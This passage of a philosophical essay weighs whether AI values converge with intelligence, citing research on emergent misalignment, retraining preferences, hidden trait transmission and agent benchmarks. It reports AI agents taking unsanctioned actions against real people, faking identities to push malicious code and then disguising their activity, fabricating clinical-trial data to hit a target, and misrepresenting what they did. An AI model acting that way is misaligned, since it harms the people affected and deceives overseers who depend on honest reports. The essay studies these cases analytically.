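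*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that Armstrong defines convergence as a claim about all human-designed superintelligences and spends the rest of his paper refuting only that claim. The post argues that even if everything he says a critic of orthogonality must believe is false, the goals of superintelligent systems could still be strongly correlated in practice, as human goals are. It adds that most developers want harmless systems, and that this might outweigh even great theoretical difficulty in making AI safe. Armstrong accepts that the first advanced systems will come from particular teams using particular methods and aiming at a narrow range of goals. For those teams, he says, orthogonality is mainly a warning that intelligence won't guarantee good goals, so they have to work on the goals directly.

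Another of Armstrong's points does apply to accidents. He asks why we should expect systems to converge when their designers miss the target. Random accidents and faulty code might just as well scatter systems over a wider range of goals. A thesis about accidents therefore has to say how often developers miss and where the misses land. Suppose that 5% of systems end up with goals their developers didn't intend, and that 2% of those unintended goals are harmful. The exception rate, which is the probability that a given system fails to acquire the values on which the others converge, is then 0.1% if we count only harmful exceptions. (Both figures are invented.)

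The theses in the last section would lower different factors in this product. If human writings give language models human values, developers will miss less often. If systems that reflect tend to find better goals, a system that starts with a bad goal may still end up with a harmless one. The share of misses that are harmful also depends on the dispute over instrumental convergence. If indifference to humans is enough to make a capable system dangerous, that share could be 80%, and the exception rate would be 4%.

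### Systems that people make harmful on purpose

For premise 2, it doesn't matter whether anyone wanted a system to have harmful goals. A dictator, for example, could want a system that cares only about his power. Armstrong describes an "anti-agent", a system whose only goal is to frustrate another agent's plans, as vengeful people already do. A thesis about well-meaning developers doesn't cover these cases.

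The fourth requirement therefore still applies, but in a milder form. A convergence thesis requires deliberate attempts to fail only when the goal is harmful and the builder can create a dangerous system. Even then, a few attempts can succeed if somebody stops the resulting systems. This is still a demanding requirement, because people who fail can try again. If each attempt independently has a 99% chance of failing, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is about 63%. In practice, people would also learn from their failures.

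A malicious builder may not need to give a superintelligence a bad goal. Armstrong imagines an oracle, a superintelligent system that does nothing but answer questions accurately. Someone could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G, which would ask the oracle what each action would lead to and choose the best one for G. The combination would be a superintelligence with goal G, although the oracle itself might have no harmful goal. Armstrong also suggests that people could get a moral AI to pursue almost any goal for a day by promising it a good enough reward. They could then switch it off in the evening and start again with a fresh copy. These tricks might not work, but they show that a convergence thesis has to cover combinations of AI systems and the ways people use them, as well as each system on its own.

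A defender of the training thesis can't plausibly say that all malicious training fails, but she can say that training a dangerous system is too expensive for most malicious people, at least at first. That claim is about money and access, though, and it gets weaker if developers publish their models for anyone to modify.

### Retraining a model's preferences

Researchers can already test how easily training changes the values of existing systems. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave language models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked which they preferred. They used many such choices to estimate how much each model valued each outcome. They then tried to replace one model's preferences with those of a simulated citizen assembly. A citizen assembly is a representative group of citizens chosen by lot to deliberate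 about public questions. In the simulation, language models played citizens whose profiles came from US census data.

The retrained model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. Training raised the share of test questions on which its preferences matched the assembly's majority vote from 73.2% to 90.6%, so disagreement fell by about two-thirds. Its political bias also fell visibly, which Mazeika and colleagues take as evidence that the new preferences generalised beyond the training questions.

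The experiment is a limited test of values because the training questions asked the model to choose between A and B, and a system can answer such questions well and still act badly. Mazeika and colleagues did check how often the model chose its own highest-valued option when it answered open-ended questions. It did so 36.6% of the time before the training and 30.0% afterwards. The training therefore preserved most of the link between the model's preferences and its open-ended answers, but that link was already weak.

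Mazeika and colleagues chose a benign target. Their method needs only a set of preferences to imitate, so someone could presumably use it to teach a model much worse ones.

### Emergent misalignment

Mazeika and colleagues changed roughly what they set out to change. Other researchers have trained models on a narrow task and found that the models' behaviour changed far beyond it, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on nothing but insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to make money, and advocated eradicating humanity.

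Researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, reckless tips on extreme sports, and even unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised the share of misaligned answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a larger Meta model, from 0.0% to 40.7%. Pushing the model's internal activity in the direction the researchers associated with honesty lowered the share only to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method.

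Models differ greatly in how susceptible they are to this effect. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, on thirteen datasets known to cause it. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, and left out questions on the subject of the training. For each kind, they calculated how far the model had moved from its original rate towards the worst possible rate. A model that misbehaved in 20% of its answers before the training and 60% afterwards would score 0.5, because its rate rose by half the distance from 20% to 100%.

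The average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. Training on harmless answers to the same prompts had almost no effect. The two newest models had the lowest scores, which is encouraging, but Domingues and colleagues did not find a consistent trend among the others. Qwen3.8-27B's score may also be low because their training method applied to only part of its unusual architecture. Gemma-4-31B scored only 0.079 overall but 0.425 for deception.

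Some researchers think people have read too much into emergent misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the popular idea that the model switches to an evil character. Before the training, they measured how close a question was to the training data in the model's internal representations. The closer it was, the more evil the answer tended to be after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil. When they changed the format of the training data from advice to code, or the reverse, but kept its content, the effect fell by 52.5% on average. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise report that a model's internal activity before the narrow training predicted how well aligned its answers were afterwards.

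Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained one model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. At first, as few as 40 good examples seemed to repair the model, and it stayed well behaved even after it was trained on bad advice again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, the bad advice could misalign the repaired model again. They conclude that both the damage and the repair are brittle and depend on superficial features of the data.

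### What retraining shows about defaults

These experiments are strong evidence against the thesis that intelligence already fixes a system's values at today's level of ability. In Domingues and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.3-70B lost less than two percentage points of capability on average after a small amount of extra training, but its score for misaligned behaviour was 0.306. Two systems can therefore be about equally capable and behave very differently. In Armstrong's terms, people who want to avoid convergence can do so, at least for now. A defender of convergence can reply that values converge only at higher levels of intelligence, but must then show that this happens before systems become dangerous.

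The experiments provide much weaker evidence about what values systems get when nobody tries to corrupt them. A system that can be trained into bad values may still develop good ones without that interference. Llama-3.3-70B gave no misaligned answers on the test before its financial training, which gives the training thesis some support. But this doesn't show that good values come without effort, because Meta had already trained the model to be a well-behaved assistant.

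Emergent misalignment is better evidence about accidents than the assembly experiment, because a developer could cause it unintentionally. Rao and colleagues point out that it is difficult to guarantee that training data contain no toxic or misaligned examples. But researchers who study the effect choose datasets that produce it, and a company would normally test a model before selling it. The research therefore shows that this kind of accident is possible, but not how often it will happen.

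The effect might even offer some support for convergence. If one bad habit brings others with it, good habits might also come together, as Goertzel would expect if human values form a connected web. But Li and colleagues found that the effects they measured faded with distance from the training data, so good training on familiar problems might do little for a system that faces a very unfamiliar one, such as whether to take control of a country.

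### The arithmetic of exceptions

A thesis that allows exceptions has to say how many. Suppose that every exception is harmful, that each system has the same exception rate *e*, and that the systems are independent, so that learning about one tells us nothing about the others. Each system then has a probability of 1 − *e* of turning out well. The probability that all of *N* systems turn out well is (1 − *e*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one exception is

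1 − (1 − *e*)^*N*.

| Exception rate | 20 systems | 100 systems | 1,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 63% | more than 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1% | 9.5% |

If, on average, only one system in 1,000 lacked good values, that would be a remarkable degree of convergence, and a group of 20 systems would be fairly safe. But a group of 1,000 would probably include at least one exception.

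The formula also shows how rare exceptions have to be. In the invented figures at the start, a convergence thesis lowered the probability of premise 2 from 50% to 1%. Getting down to 1% requires an exception rate of at most about one in 2,000 for 20 systems, and about one in 100,000 for 1,000 systems. As long as the resulting probability is small, ten times as many systems require an exception rate about ten times lower.

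*N* has to count every dangerous system that people ever build, not just those that exist at one time. If developers build 20 such systems a year and each has a 0.1% chance of being an exception, the chance of at least one exception is 2% in the first year and 63% over fifty years. A thesis that implies the next few systems will be safe may therefore give little assurance about the rest of the century, unless the exception rate falls or the early systems help to control later ones.

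### Why copies are not independent

If a company runs a million copies of a model, they count as roughly one system toward *N* in the formula. The copies have the same weights, the numbers that training produced, so they presumably have the same final goals. If one has good values, the others do too.

Suppose that 1,000 systems are all copies of one model, and that the exception rate is 0.1%. The chance of at least one exception is then only 0.1%, compared with 63% if the systems were independent, but if one copy is an exception, all 1,000 are. The expected number of exceptions is one in both cases, although independent systems would very probably produce no more than three.

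Most real cases are somewhere in between. Developers often adapt one model for many uses, and the adapted versions inherit much from the original. If 1,000 systems came from 20 original models and inherited their values perfectly, the chance of an exception would be 2%. But adapted versions may not always inherit values perfectly, because further training can give one version different values from the rest, as in emergent misalignment.

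Separately trained systems may also fail together. They learn from much of the same data, which Mazeika and colleagues think is why larger models have more similar preferences. Models can also learn from each other. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code until it was misaligned, then had it produce sequences of numbers. After they removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, training another model on the remaining sequences could still misalign it. So a company that trains a new model on an old one's output may pass on a fault that nobody can see in the data.

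Uncertainty about the exception rate has a similar effect. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a training method never produces exceptions, and a 10% chance that it produces them at a rate of 1%. The average rate is 0.1%, and someone who puts that average into the formula will get a 63% chance of at least one exception among 1,000 systems. She will overestimate the danger, because the correct figure is about 10%.

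### Containment by friendly systems

An exception need not lead to catastrophe if other systems stop it. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that if friendly AI has a decent head start, paperclip maximisers will have very little hope of taking over. Friendly systems could watch for intrusions, repair weak software, and refuse to cooperate with a system that behaves suspiciously.

Suppose the friendly systems contain 90% of exceptions. With an exception rate of 0.1%, the probability that a given system is an exception and also escapes containment is 0.01%. For 1,000 systems, the probability that at least one exception escapes is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000, or about 9.5%. This is more than a tenth of the 63% probability without containment, because there may be several exceptions and each has its own chance of escaping. To reduce the probability to 1%, the friendly systems would have to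 contain about 99% of exceptions.

This calculation assumes that containment succeeds or fails independently for each exception. It might instead work for all of them or for none, for instance because the friendly systems all share a blind spot. If there is a 90% chance that it works for all of them, the chance that at least one escapes is 6.3% rather than 9.5%, but any failure lets every exception escape.

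Enough friendly systems must also exist when the exception appears. If nearly all capable systems are copies of one model, and that model is the exception, there is no friendly majority to contain it. Having many independent models makes it more likely that at least one will be harmful, but also more likely that the others can stop it. Their success depends partly on whether attacking is easier than defending, as it may be when a friendly system has to protect every power station and a harmful one needs to break into only a few.

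We also shouldn't count containment twice. Premise 3 of the catastrophe argument says that humans will fail to stop harmful systems, and friendly AI is one of the means they might use to stop them. Someone who has already lowered the probability of premise 3 because of friendly AI can't lower the probability of premise 2 for the same reason.

### An AI Security Institute test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran an evaluation that seems to offer a real exception rate. AISI's *Incident Report* says that testers gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks, running it 122 times with seven models. They deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber behaviour. In 10 of the runs, about 8%, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

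AISI counted 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to pressure one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected it, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

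The 8% figure is a share of runs, so we can't use it as an estimate of *e*, which is a share of systems. If we did, the formula would make an exception among 50 systems look almost certain. The 122 runs came from only seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. We can't conclude from one model misbehaving in a fifth of its runs that a fifth of future models will have harmful goals.

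The runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge and told them how to reuse its accounts. Later agents used what it had left. AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from one agent's sustained activity.

It is also unclear what the actions reveal about final goals. AISI says the agents acted this way to complete the task. Some had faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible within the rules, but others misbehaved even when they had what they needed. Nobody had told them not to deceive people, and AISI doesn't yet know how far they believed they were in a fictional test. An agent with no wish to harm people might have behaved this way because it cared too much about its task or thought nobody would get hurt.

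These conditions differ from those in which the public uses the models, and AISI says it can't tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. The true exception rate for dangerous systems could be far below 8%. It could also be higher, because systems capable enough to cause a catastrophe may differ from the ones AISI tested and may be better at hiding what they do.

The test is more informative about containment. The agents' attempts failed partly because people were careful. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected that a file was malicious opened it in a secure environment. AISI says that in several cases the agents came close to succeeding. The agents also helped one another, which the calculation with 90% containment doesn't account for. If one exception can teach others how to escape, the others become harder to contain.

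Even with better tests, it would be hard to show that exceptions are rare enough. If 20 independently developed systems all turn out well, we can be 95% confident only that the exception rate is below about 14%. To be equally confident that it is below 0.1%, we would need about 3,000 such systems with no exceptions. We can't safely build that many dangerous systems, so a convergence thesis also needs an explanation of why exceptions would be rare.

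## Whether it governs what systems do or only what they judge

Exceptions might be rare because capable systems know right from wrong. But a catastrophe depends on what systems do, and moral knowledge doesn't always guide action, since a bank clerk can know that theft is wrong and still steal. Such knowledge protects people only if systems act on it.

### Good answers without good goals

Dung replies that the danger would remain even if the entanglement thesis were true, because moral reasoning is an ability and the catastrophe argument depends on goals. A superintelligence might be better than anyone at working out what it ought to do, and write outstanding ethics papers, without caring about any of it. If its only final goal is to make paperclips, knowing that it is wrong to kill people for their atoms gives it no motive to spare them, just as knowing the rules of chess doesn't give anyone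 a motive to play.

Moral knowledge could even make a harmful system more effective. Swindlers succeed partly because they know what other people think is fair and whom those people will trust. If a system learns about morality to predict people, it can use the same knowledge to deceive them.

Dung thinks a system would usually have no reason to replace its goal even if it saw that the goal was bad, because it would judge the change by the goal it already has. Dung gives the example of someone who wants his football team to win. By the standard of that goal, ceasing to want this would be a bad idea, because he might then join the other side and make his team less likely to win.

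According to Dung, anyone who wants to refute orthogonality has to show that a system can't have or learn certain problem-solving abilities unless it has particular final goals. Reinforcement learning suggests the opposite, at least for narrow abilities. Researchers can train a system to become excellent at obtaining almost any reward they choose, including a pointless one. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles collecting points instead of playing the game as its designers intended. But Dung leaves open whether training on any reward whatsoever could produce all the abilities of a superintelligence. If only a few kinds of reward could, a superintelligence's abilities would limit which final goals it could have.

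Railton's version of entanglement might meet Dung's demand, depending on what Railton means by a capacity to be "appropriately responsive" to what matters ethically. If it means noticing that someone is in pain, a torturer has the capacity too. If it means being moved by the pain, a system with the capacity would have some moral motivation. Railton would then need evidence that general intelligence brings the motivation as well as the perception.

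### The amoralist

The argument from moral knowledge seems to avoid this difficulty, because one of its premises is motivational internalism, which ties moral judgment to motivation. Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgment and doesn't predict what effects moral knowledge will have.

Philosophers usually test internalism with the amoralist, a person who understands morality well but is completely unmoved by it. An example is a professor of ethics who gives excellent advice about promises and breaks her own without guilt. Critics of internalism say she sincerely judges that she ought to keep her promises but has no motivation to do so. If they are right, internalism is false.

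Internalists usually accept that such people can exist, and deny only that the professor is making a sincere moral judgment. When she says "I ought to keep this promise", she may mean only that other people call it right, which the philosopher R. M. Hare described as using "ought" in inverted commas. Or she may not fully grasp what moral words mean. Either way, internalists reject her judgment because it doesn't move her, which puts no limit on how intelligent she could be.

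All bachelors are necessarily unmarried, but a bachelor can still get married, and we would then just stop calling him a bachelor. Similarly, internalism would still be true if Dung's superintelligence called killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips. It would follow only that the system hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung remarks is not comforting.

The argument therefore uses "know" in two senses. In the first, a system knows that killing is wrong if it reliably gives the right answer and the right reasons. A superintelligence would presumably know moral truths in this sense, but the professor does too, and she isn't motivated by them. In the second, a system knows that killing is wrong only if it also sincerely judges that it is. If internalism is true, a system with this second kind of knowledge must have some motivation not to kill, but a system could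 be superintelligent and lack that knowledge.

A defender could answer that a system that doesn't fully grasp moral concepts isn't a superintelligence, because a superintelligence surpasses humans in virtually every field. But such a system could be just as dangerous whatever it is called. Bostrom makes a similar point in a passage quoted in the forum post *the domain of orthogonality*. He says that even if anyone who fully understood the moral facts would have to act on them, an agent might reason perfectly about means but lack a faculty it needs for that understanding.

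Dung suggests that psychopaths may be real amoralists, while Railton uses their cognitive deficits as evidence that moral and general abilities develop together. The better psychopaths understand morality, the stronger the case that understanding can exist without motivation. Poorer understanding would instead support Railton's view, though perhaps only about human brains.

### Weaker forms of internalism

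The discussion so far assumes strong internalism, on which a sincere moral judgment always brings some motivation. Many philosophers accept only a conditional form, on which someone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it if she meets some condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. This allows for a severely depressed woman who sincerely thinks she ought to visit her mother but feels no inclination to go.

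Dung points out that a superintelligence might not be in condition C. If C is having a normal human psychology, an AI could easily lack one. Practical rationality is a more promising candidate for C, since we would expect a superintelligence to be rational. But if rationality means only choosing effective means to one's ends, a paperclip maximiser can be perfectly rational and have no moral motivation. If it also means responding to moral reasons, rational systems will be moved by those reasons, but we can't infer that a system is rational in this sense from its skill at planning.

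On many versions of internalism, moral motivation is also defeasible, meaning that other motives can override it. Suppose that a system values each human life as much as a million paperclips. It has a real moral motivation and won't kill anyone for a thousand paperclips. But the matter in the Earth would make about 6 × 10²⁷ paperclips weighing a gram each, while eight billion lives are worth only 8 × 10¹⁵ paperclips to this system. For the lives to outweigh the paperclips, each would have to be worth more than about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ of them. So "some motivation" might stop a system from killing for a small gain but not from killing everyone for a large enough one.

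### The premise that would repair the argument

To turn moral knowledge into good conduct, the argument needs this premise:

*Any system that can work out what it morally ought to do is motivated to do it, and this motivation outweighs its other goals whenever they conflict.*

The first half ties the motivation to the ability to find the right answer, so it rules out amoralists. The second half rules out a system that values a life at a million paperclips. Ordinary internalism doesn't imply either half.

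Häggström's 2021 paper had already built most of this into its definition of internalism, the view that any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows the true morality must act in accordance with it. He calls the combination of this view with moral realism and the knowability of morality the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and he is sceptical of it. Dung's objection about sincerity doesn't apply to Häggström's version of internalism, which is directly about conduct. But this version is much harder to defend. People often do what they believe to be wrong, so it can't be true of every agent with moral knowledge. A Kantian can say that these people are not rational enough, but then has to explain how greater rationality would supply the missing motivation.

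A convergence thesis can manage with less. It doesn't matter for the catastrophe argument if a system tells white lies, or if the link between knowledge and action is a matter of fact and not of necessity. It would be enough that nearly all systems with dangerous capability can tell that it is wrong to wipe out or disempower humanity, and that this moves them strongly enough not to do it. (This assumes that morality does forbid it.)

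Even this weaker link between judgment and action has to be very reliable. Suppose that 99.9% of systems reach the right moral judgments and that 99% of those act on them. Then about 98.9% of systems (0.999 × 0.99) turn out well, and about 1.1% are exceptions. If every exception is harmful and the systems are independent, the chance of at least one exception among 20 systems is about 20%. If every system acted on its judgments, the chance would be about 2%. A thesis that explained only why systems reach the right judgments would therefore leave most of the risk unaddressed.

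### Can reflection change a system's goals?

Human experience is the best reason to think that moral knowledge can change what an agent wants. People give up careers, religions and political causes because they come to think them wrong. Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. Most of the outstanding researchers left Germany and Austria and spoke out, so their insight apparently affected what they did. The example is weaker than it looks, because many of them were Jewish and had a more urgent reason to leave. There were also exceptions, and Dung thinks Werner Heisenberg was the most striking.

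Müller and Cannon use this human ability to object to the catastrophe argument. They accept both of its premises, but only if the first is about general intelligence, which includes this ability, and the second is about instrumental intelligence, which doesn't. They conclude that the argument is invalid because "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises.

Müller and Cannon also consider a repair, on which a system could see that its goals are wrong but lack the motivation to change them. They reply that this would need a good deal of support, and ask whether moral insight without moral motivation is possible, whether a superintelligence could lack motivation altogether, and whether a system without motivation would be dangerous. Dung's answer to the first question is the amoralist. The last question is less of a problem for the catastrophe argument than it seems, because a system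 with no motivation would presumably do nothing, but a paperclip maximiser lacks only moral motivation. Müller and Cannon are right, though, that someone who accepts this repair no longer needs orthogonality, since she can grant that all intelligent systems reach the same moral conclusions and still fear what they will do.

Häggström answered them in 2021 by going through the four possibilities they had listed. He agrees that a superintelligence would be able to reflect on its goals, since it can do whatever humans can. He also agrees that it would act on any goals it had revised, because he takes an AI's goals to be whatever it acts to achieve. He is unsure how often it would reflect on its final goals, and thinks this may depend on its design. But he expects that a system that did reflect would rarely or never revise its final goals, for the reason in Dung's football example. A system whose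 goal is to make paperclips would ask which goal leads to more paperclips, and the answer would nearly always be the goal it already has.

Müller and Cannon also ask why the Go program, if it can think that killing all humans would help it win, can't think that this has "negative utility". Häggström replies that it can consider both thoughts but will accept only those that are true, just as greater intelligence doesn't make anyone more likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If the program cares only about Go, "negative utility" means winning fewer games to it, so it would be false that the killing has negative utility if it wouldn't affect the program's games. If the phrase means more suffering and less pleasure, the program can agree that killing everyone has negative utility and do it anyway, because it doesn't care about suffering.

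This reply works only if suffering can't move a system independently of its goals, which the Tall Order denies. Häggström admits the problem. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a paperclip maximiser couldn't recognise that preserving ecosystems is a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that such a system had never really had the final goal of maximising paperclips, and that its goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. In the 2021 paper he concedes that this answer has "a bit of circularity to it", because it assumes that a system can have a stable final goal of that kind.

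Häggström's answer resembles the internalist's treatment of the amoralist. The internalist says that a judgment is moral only if it moves the person who makes it, and Häggström says that a goal is final only if moral insight wouldn't lead the system to give it up. We can't infer from either definition how the systems people build will behave.

In his 2024 paper, Dung considers the objection that humans revise their final goals. He suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. Hunger strikers are a difficulty for this suggestion, because they still feel hungry but care more about something else. Food isn't their overriding goal in the way that paperclips are the maximiser's. Dung also suggests that humans and AI systems may differ, because the training reward fixes an AI's goals independently of its reasoning. That fits the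 systems he describes, which learn to maximise a score, better than it fits language models, which learn much of what they know by predicting human writing.

Müller and Cannon themselves say that people often reflect on their goals when two of them conflict. A woman who gives up a promotion to see more of her children uses one thing she cares about to judge another. Her decision doesn't show that reason can give an agent a concern it never had. A paperclip maximiser has no second concern by which to judge its goal, so Häggström's conclusion is plausible for a system with a single fixed goal. A system trained on human writing might have many goals, and could then revise some in light of others.

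Such revision need not lead every system to the same goals. Häggström credits Armstrong with the idea that a system's goals may move through a space of possible goals until they settle. There is one place to settle if the Tall Order is true and very many if orthogonality is true. There could also be a moderate number, and the outcome would then depend on which goals developers had first given the system. Goals could also change under pressure. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that promises a paperclip maximiser 10¹⁷ paperclips if it adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and threatens to destroy it otherwise. The maximiser agrees because that yields more paperclips. A similar threat might persuade a friendly system to stop caring about people.

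### What language models choose

Nobody can test a superintelligence, but researchers have compared what language models say they value with what they choose. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, tested ten models, five from American companies and five from Chinese ones. The models first answered a standard questionnaire that measures ten basic values, such as benevolence, security and power. They rated how much they resembled the people it describes.

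The researchers then took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and wrote 15,000 multiple-choice questions about them. In one, a mother complains that her former partner is taking their three-year-old son to his new girlfriend's house without consulting her. The options include insisting that he consult her in future and proposing a meeting to go over what they had agreed. Each of the four options expresses a different value, so a model's choices show how often it favours each value.

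The models' choices were almost identical in this respect. The correlation between any two models' profiles across the ten values was between 0.99 and 1.00, where 1 means the profiles have exactly the same shape. Between pairs of human participants, it ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. This looks like very strong evidence that models converge. The average human profile also correlated with the models' at 0.99, which makes it look as if they converge on human values.

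Some of the variation between people is noise, because each person answered only enough questions for researchers to estimate how often they chose a given value to within 15 percentage points, while nearly all the models answered all 15,000. A correlation between overall profiles also doesn't show that two models gave the same advice to the same person. And some options may have been better advice. A model might suggest a meeting to the mother because that usually works, whatever the model values.

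The link between declared values and choices was much weaker. The correlation was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the 47 people whose answers Huang and colleagues kept. At 0.32, declared values account for only about a tenth of the variation in choices. Both figures are rough because they compare only ten values. The questionnaire answers also varied more with the wording of the instructions than the choices did, which may partly explain the gap. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines how the method of eliciting preferences can affect the size of such gaps.

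Huang and colleagues also compared how well four models recognise a value with how well they adopt it. The models picked the option that best expressed a given value 88.7% of the time on average, and did slightly worse when they had to answer as a person who held that value. Gemini-2.5-Pro had the largest average drop, 3.9%, and its largest drop on a single value was 6.6%, for achievement. So the models could mostly choose in line with a value when told to.

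Despite the paper's title, the models in this study took no action beyond selecting one of four written options, and their choices had no consequences. The near-perfect correlations are therefore evidence that models converge in their judgments about what someone should do. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that is slightly closer to action, though it still tests only what models write. A model states which values it would encourage in a situation, then writes its own advice to the user, either immediately or after four steps of reasoning.

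### What they do as agents

Researchers have to give a model tools and a task to learn how it acts. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models this way in 394 simulated environments. Each of the 4,335 tasks contained a conflict between two values, which the instructions left implicit. Another language model read the record of the agent's actions and scored how far they served each value.

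Dong and colleagues gave four models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as tasks. The same model had very different value priorities in the two formats, which is a serious problem for predicting conduct from studies like Huang's.

The agents nevertheless resembled each other. Care or loyalty ranked first among five moral values in 11 of the 14 agents, which spanned ten model families. So conduct may converge somewhat, though not in the way one would expect from the questionnaires. The agents' priorities were also easy to change. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a change in the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, moved conformity from seventh place to second. When the researchers wrote a ranking of the five moral values into the harness's built-in instructions, GPT-5.4 reproduced it exactly. These were conflicts between respectable values, and an agent that ranks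 loyalty above fairness isn't necessarily dangerous. But anyone defending a thesis about models' values has to explain why those values would still guide action when someone else writes the software and the instructions.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to the amoralist. It gave 12 models tasks in which the easiest way to meet a performance target was to break an ethical, legal or safety rule stated in the instructions. In one scenario, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial. The database contained 30 eligible patients and 25 whose test results were just above the limit. An agent running MiniMax-M2.7 decided without evidence that the 25 results were probably data entry errors and replaced them with invented ones.

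Nine of the 12 models committed serious violations in at least 25% of their runs, with Grok-4.20 the worst at 62.8%. Four of the models also served as judges, and the scoring left out each judge's verdicts on its own runs. When Li, Fung and colleagues later asked the models to assess what they had done, the models often judged it unethical. The models could therefore recognise that their actions were wrong, but this ability hadn't governed what they did.

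This supports Dung's distinction between moral ability and moral motivation, but it doesn't show that the models resemble the professor who knows she is breaking a promise and doesn't care. A model that condemns an action afterwards may not have been thinking about its ethics at the time. The MiniMax agent had found an excuse, as people do. We can't infer a harmful final goal from these runs either, because the agents were trying to finish tasks that people had given them. For a convergence thesis, though, an excuse can be as bad as indifference, because knowing that takeovers are wrong won't stop a system that can persuade itself that its own takeover is a correction of errors.

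Other researchers have found similar gaps. According to *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), agents that operate websites often named a value such as sustainability in their reasoning and found the relevant products but didn't consistently act on the value, though this could be a failure of competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes an experiment in which models that did well on ordinary safety tests misbehaved only when they had autonomy and conflicting goals. It also describes a two-week trial in which 20 researchers worked with agents that had access to email and a computer's files. The agents systematically misrepresented whom they served and what they had done.

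What some models say they like does have some connection with what they do, even when nobody has asked them to act on their preferences. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports an experiment in which models had to send money to various recipients with a tool that always returned an error. Researchers counted how many times each model tried, and asked the models how much they would like a donation to go to each recipient, on a scale from 0 to 100. The correlation between liking and persistence was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A defender of the training thesis can therefore fairly say that the values models learn show up in their behavior as well as in their judgments.

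She can also point to Claude Opus 4.7, which committed no serious violations in 80 runs of the test by Li, Fung and colleagues. This shows that a capable model can respect stated rules under pressure, although its true failure rate could still be as high as about 9%, because the test had only 40 scenarios. It doesn't show that capability was the cause. When the researchers compared models with their predecessors, the violation rate had fallen in five product families and risen in four. The larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models did worse than the smaller one, while the larger of two Qwen models did better. If greater intelligence brought moral knowledge and conduct together, we would expect more consistent improvement, unless the effect begins only at a level of ability these models haven't reached.

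## Whether it takes effect before dangerous capability

If intelligence improves conduct only above some level of ability, a convergence thesis can be true and still take effect too late to prevent catastrophe. Suppose every AI more intelligent than the best physicists is kind, but an AI no better than a good hacker can cripple a country. People would have to survive the less intelligent AIs before they could benefit from the kind ones.

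The timing test therefore compares two levels of capability. The danger threshold is the level at which dangerous capability begins. The convergence threshold is the level at which nearly all systems have the shared values and act on them. A thesis passes if its convergence threshold is no higher than the danger threshold.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes the hope that AIs might become more moral as they become more powerful, so that by the time they could threaten us "they might also have the decency to refrain". The paper cautions against relying on this. Even if intelligence does lead to morality, whether AIs become moral before they become dangerous also depends on matters unrelated to ethics, such as how well people protect power stations.

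### Where the thresholds might be

The argument from moral knowledge is about superintelligence, so it predicts convergence only at a very high level of capability. Armstrong defines a superhuman AI as one that exceeds the best human at all or almost all tasks, and a human-level AI as one that does any task at least as well as an average human. An AI between these levels could do a lot of harm. A system that attacks computer networks better than anyone but writes mediocre novels isn't superhuman by this definition, so a thesis about superhuman systems implies nothing about its goals.

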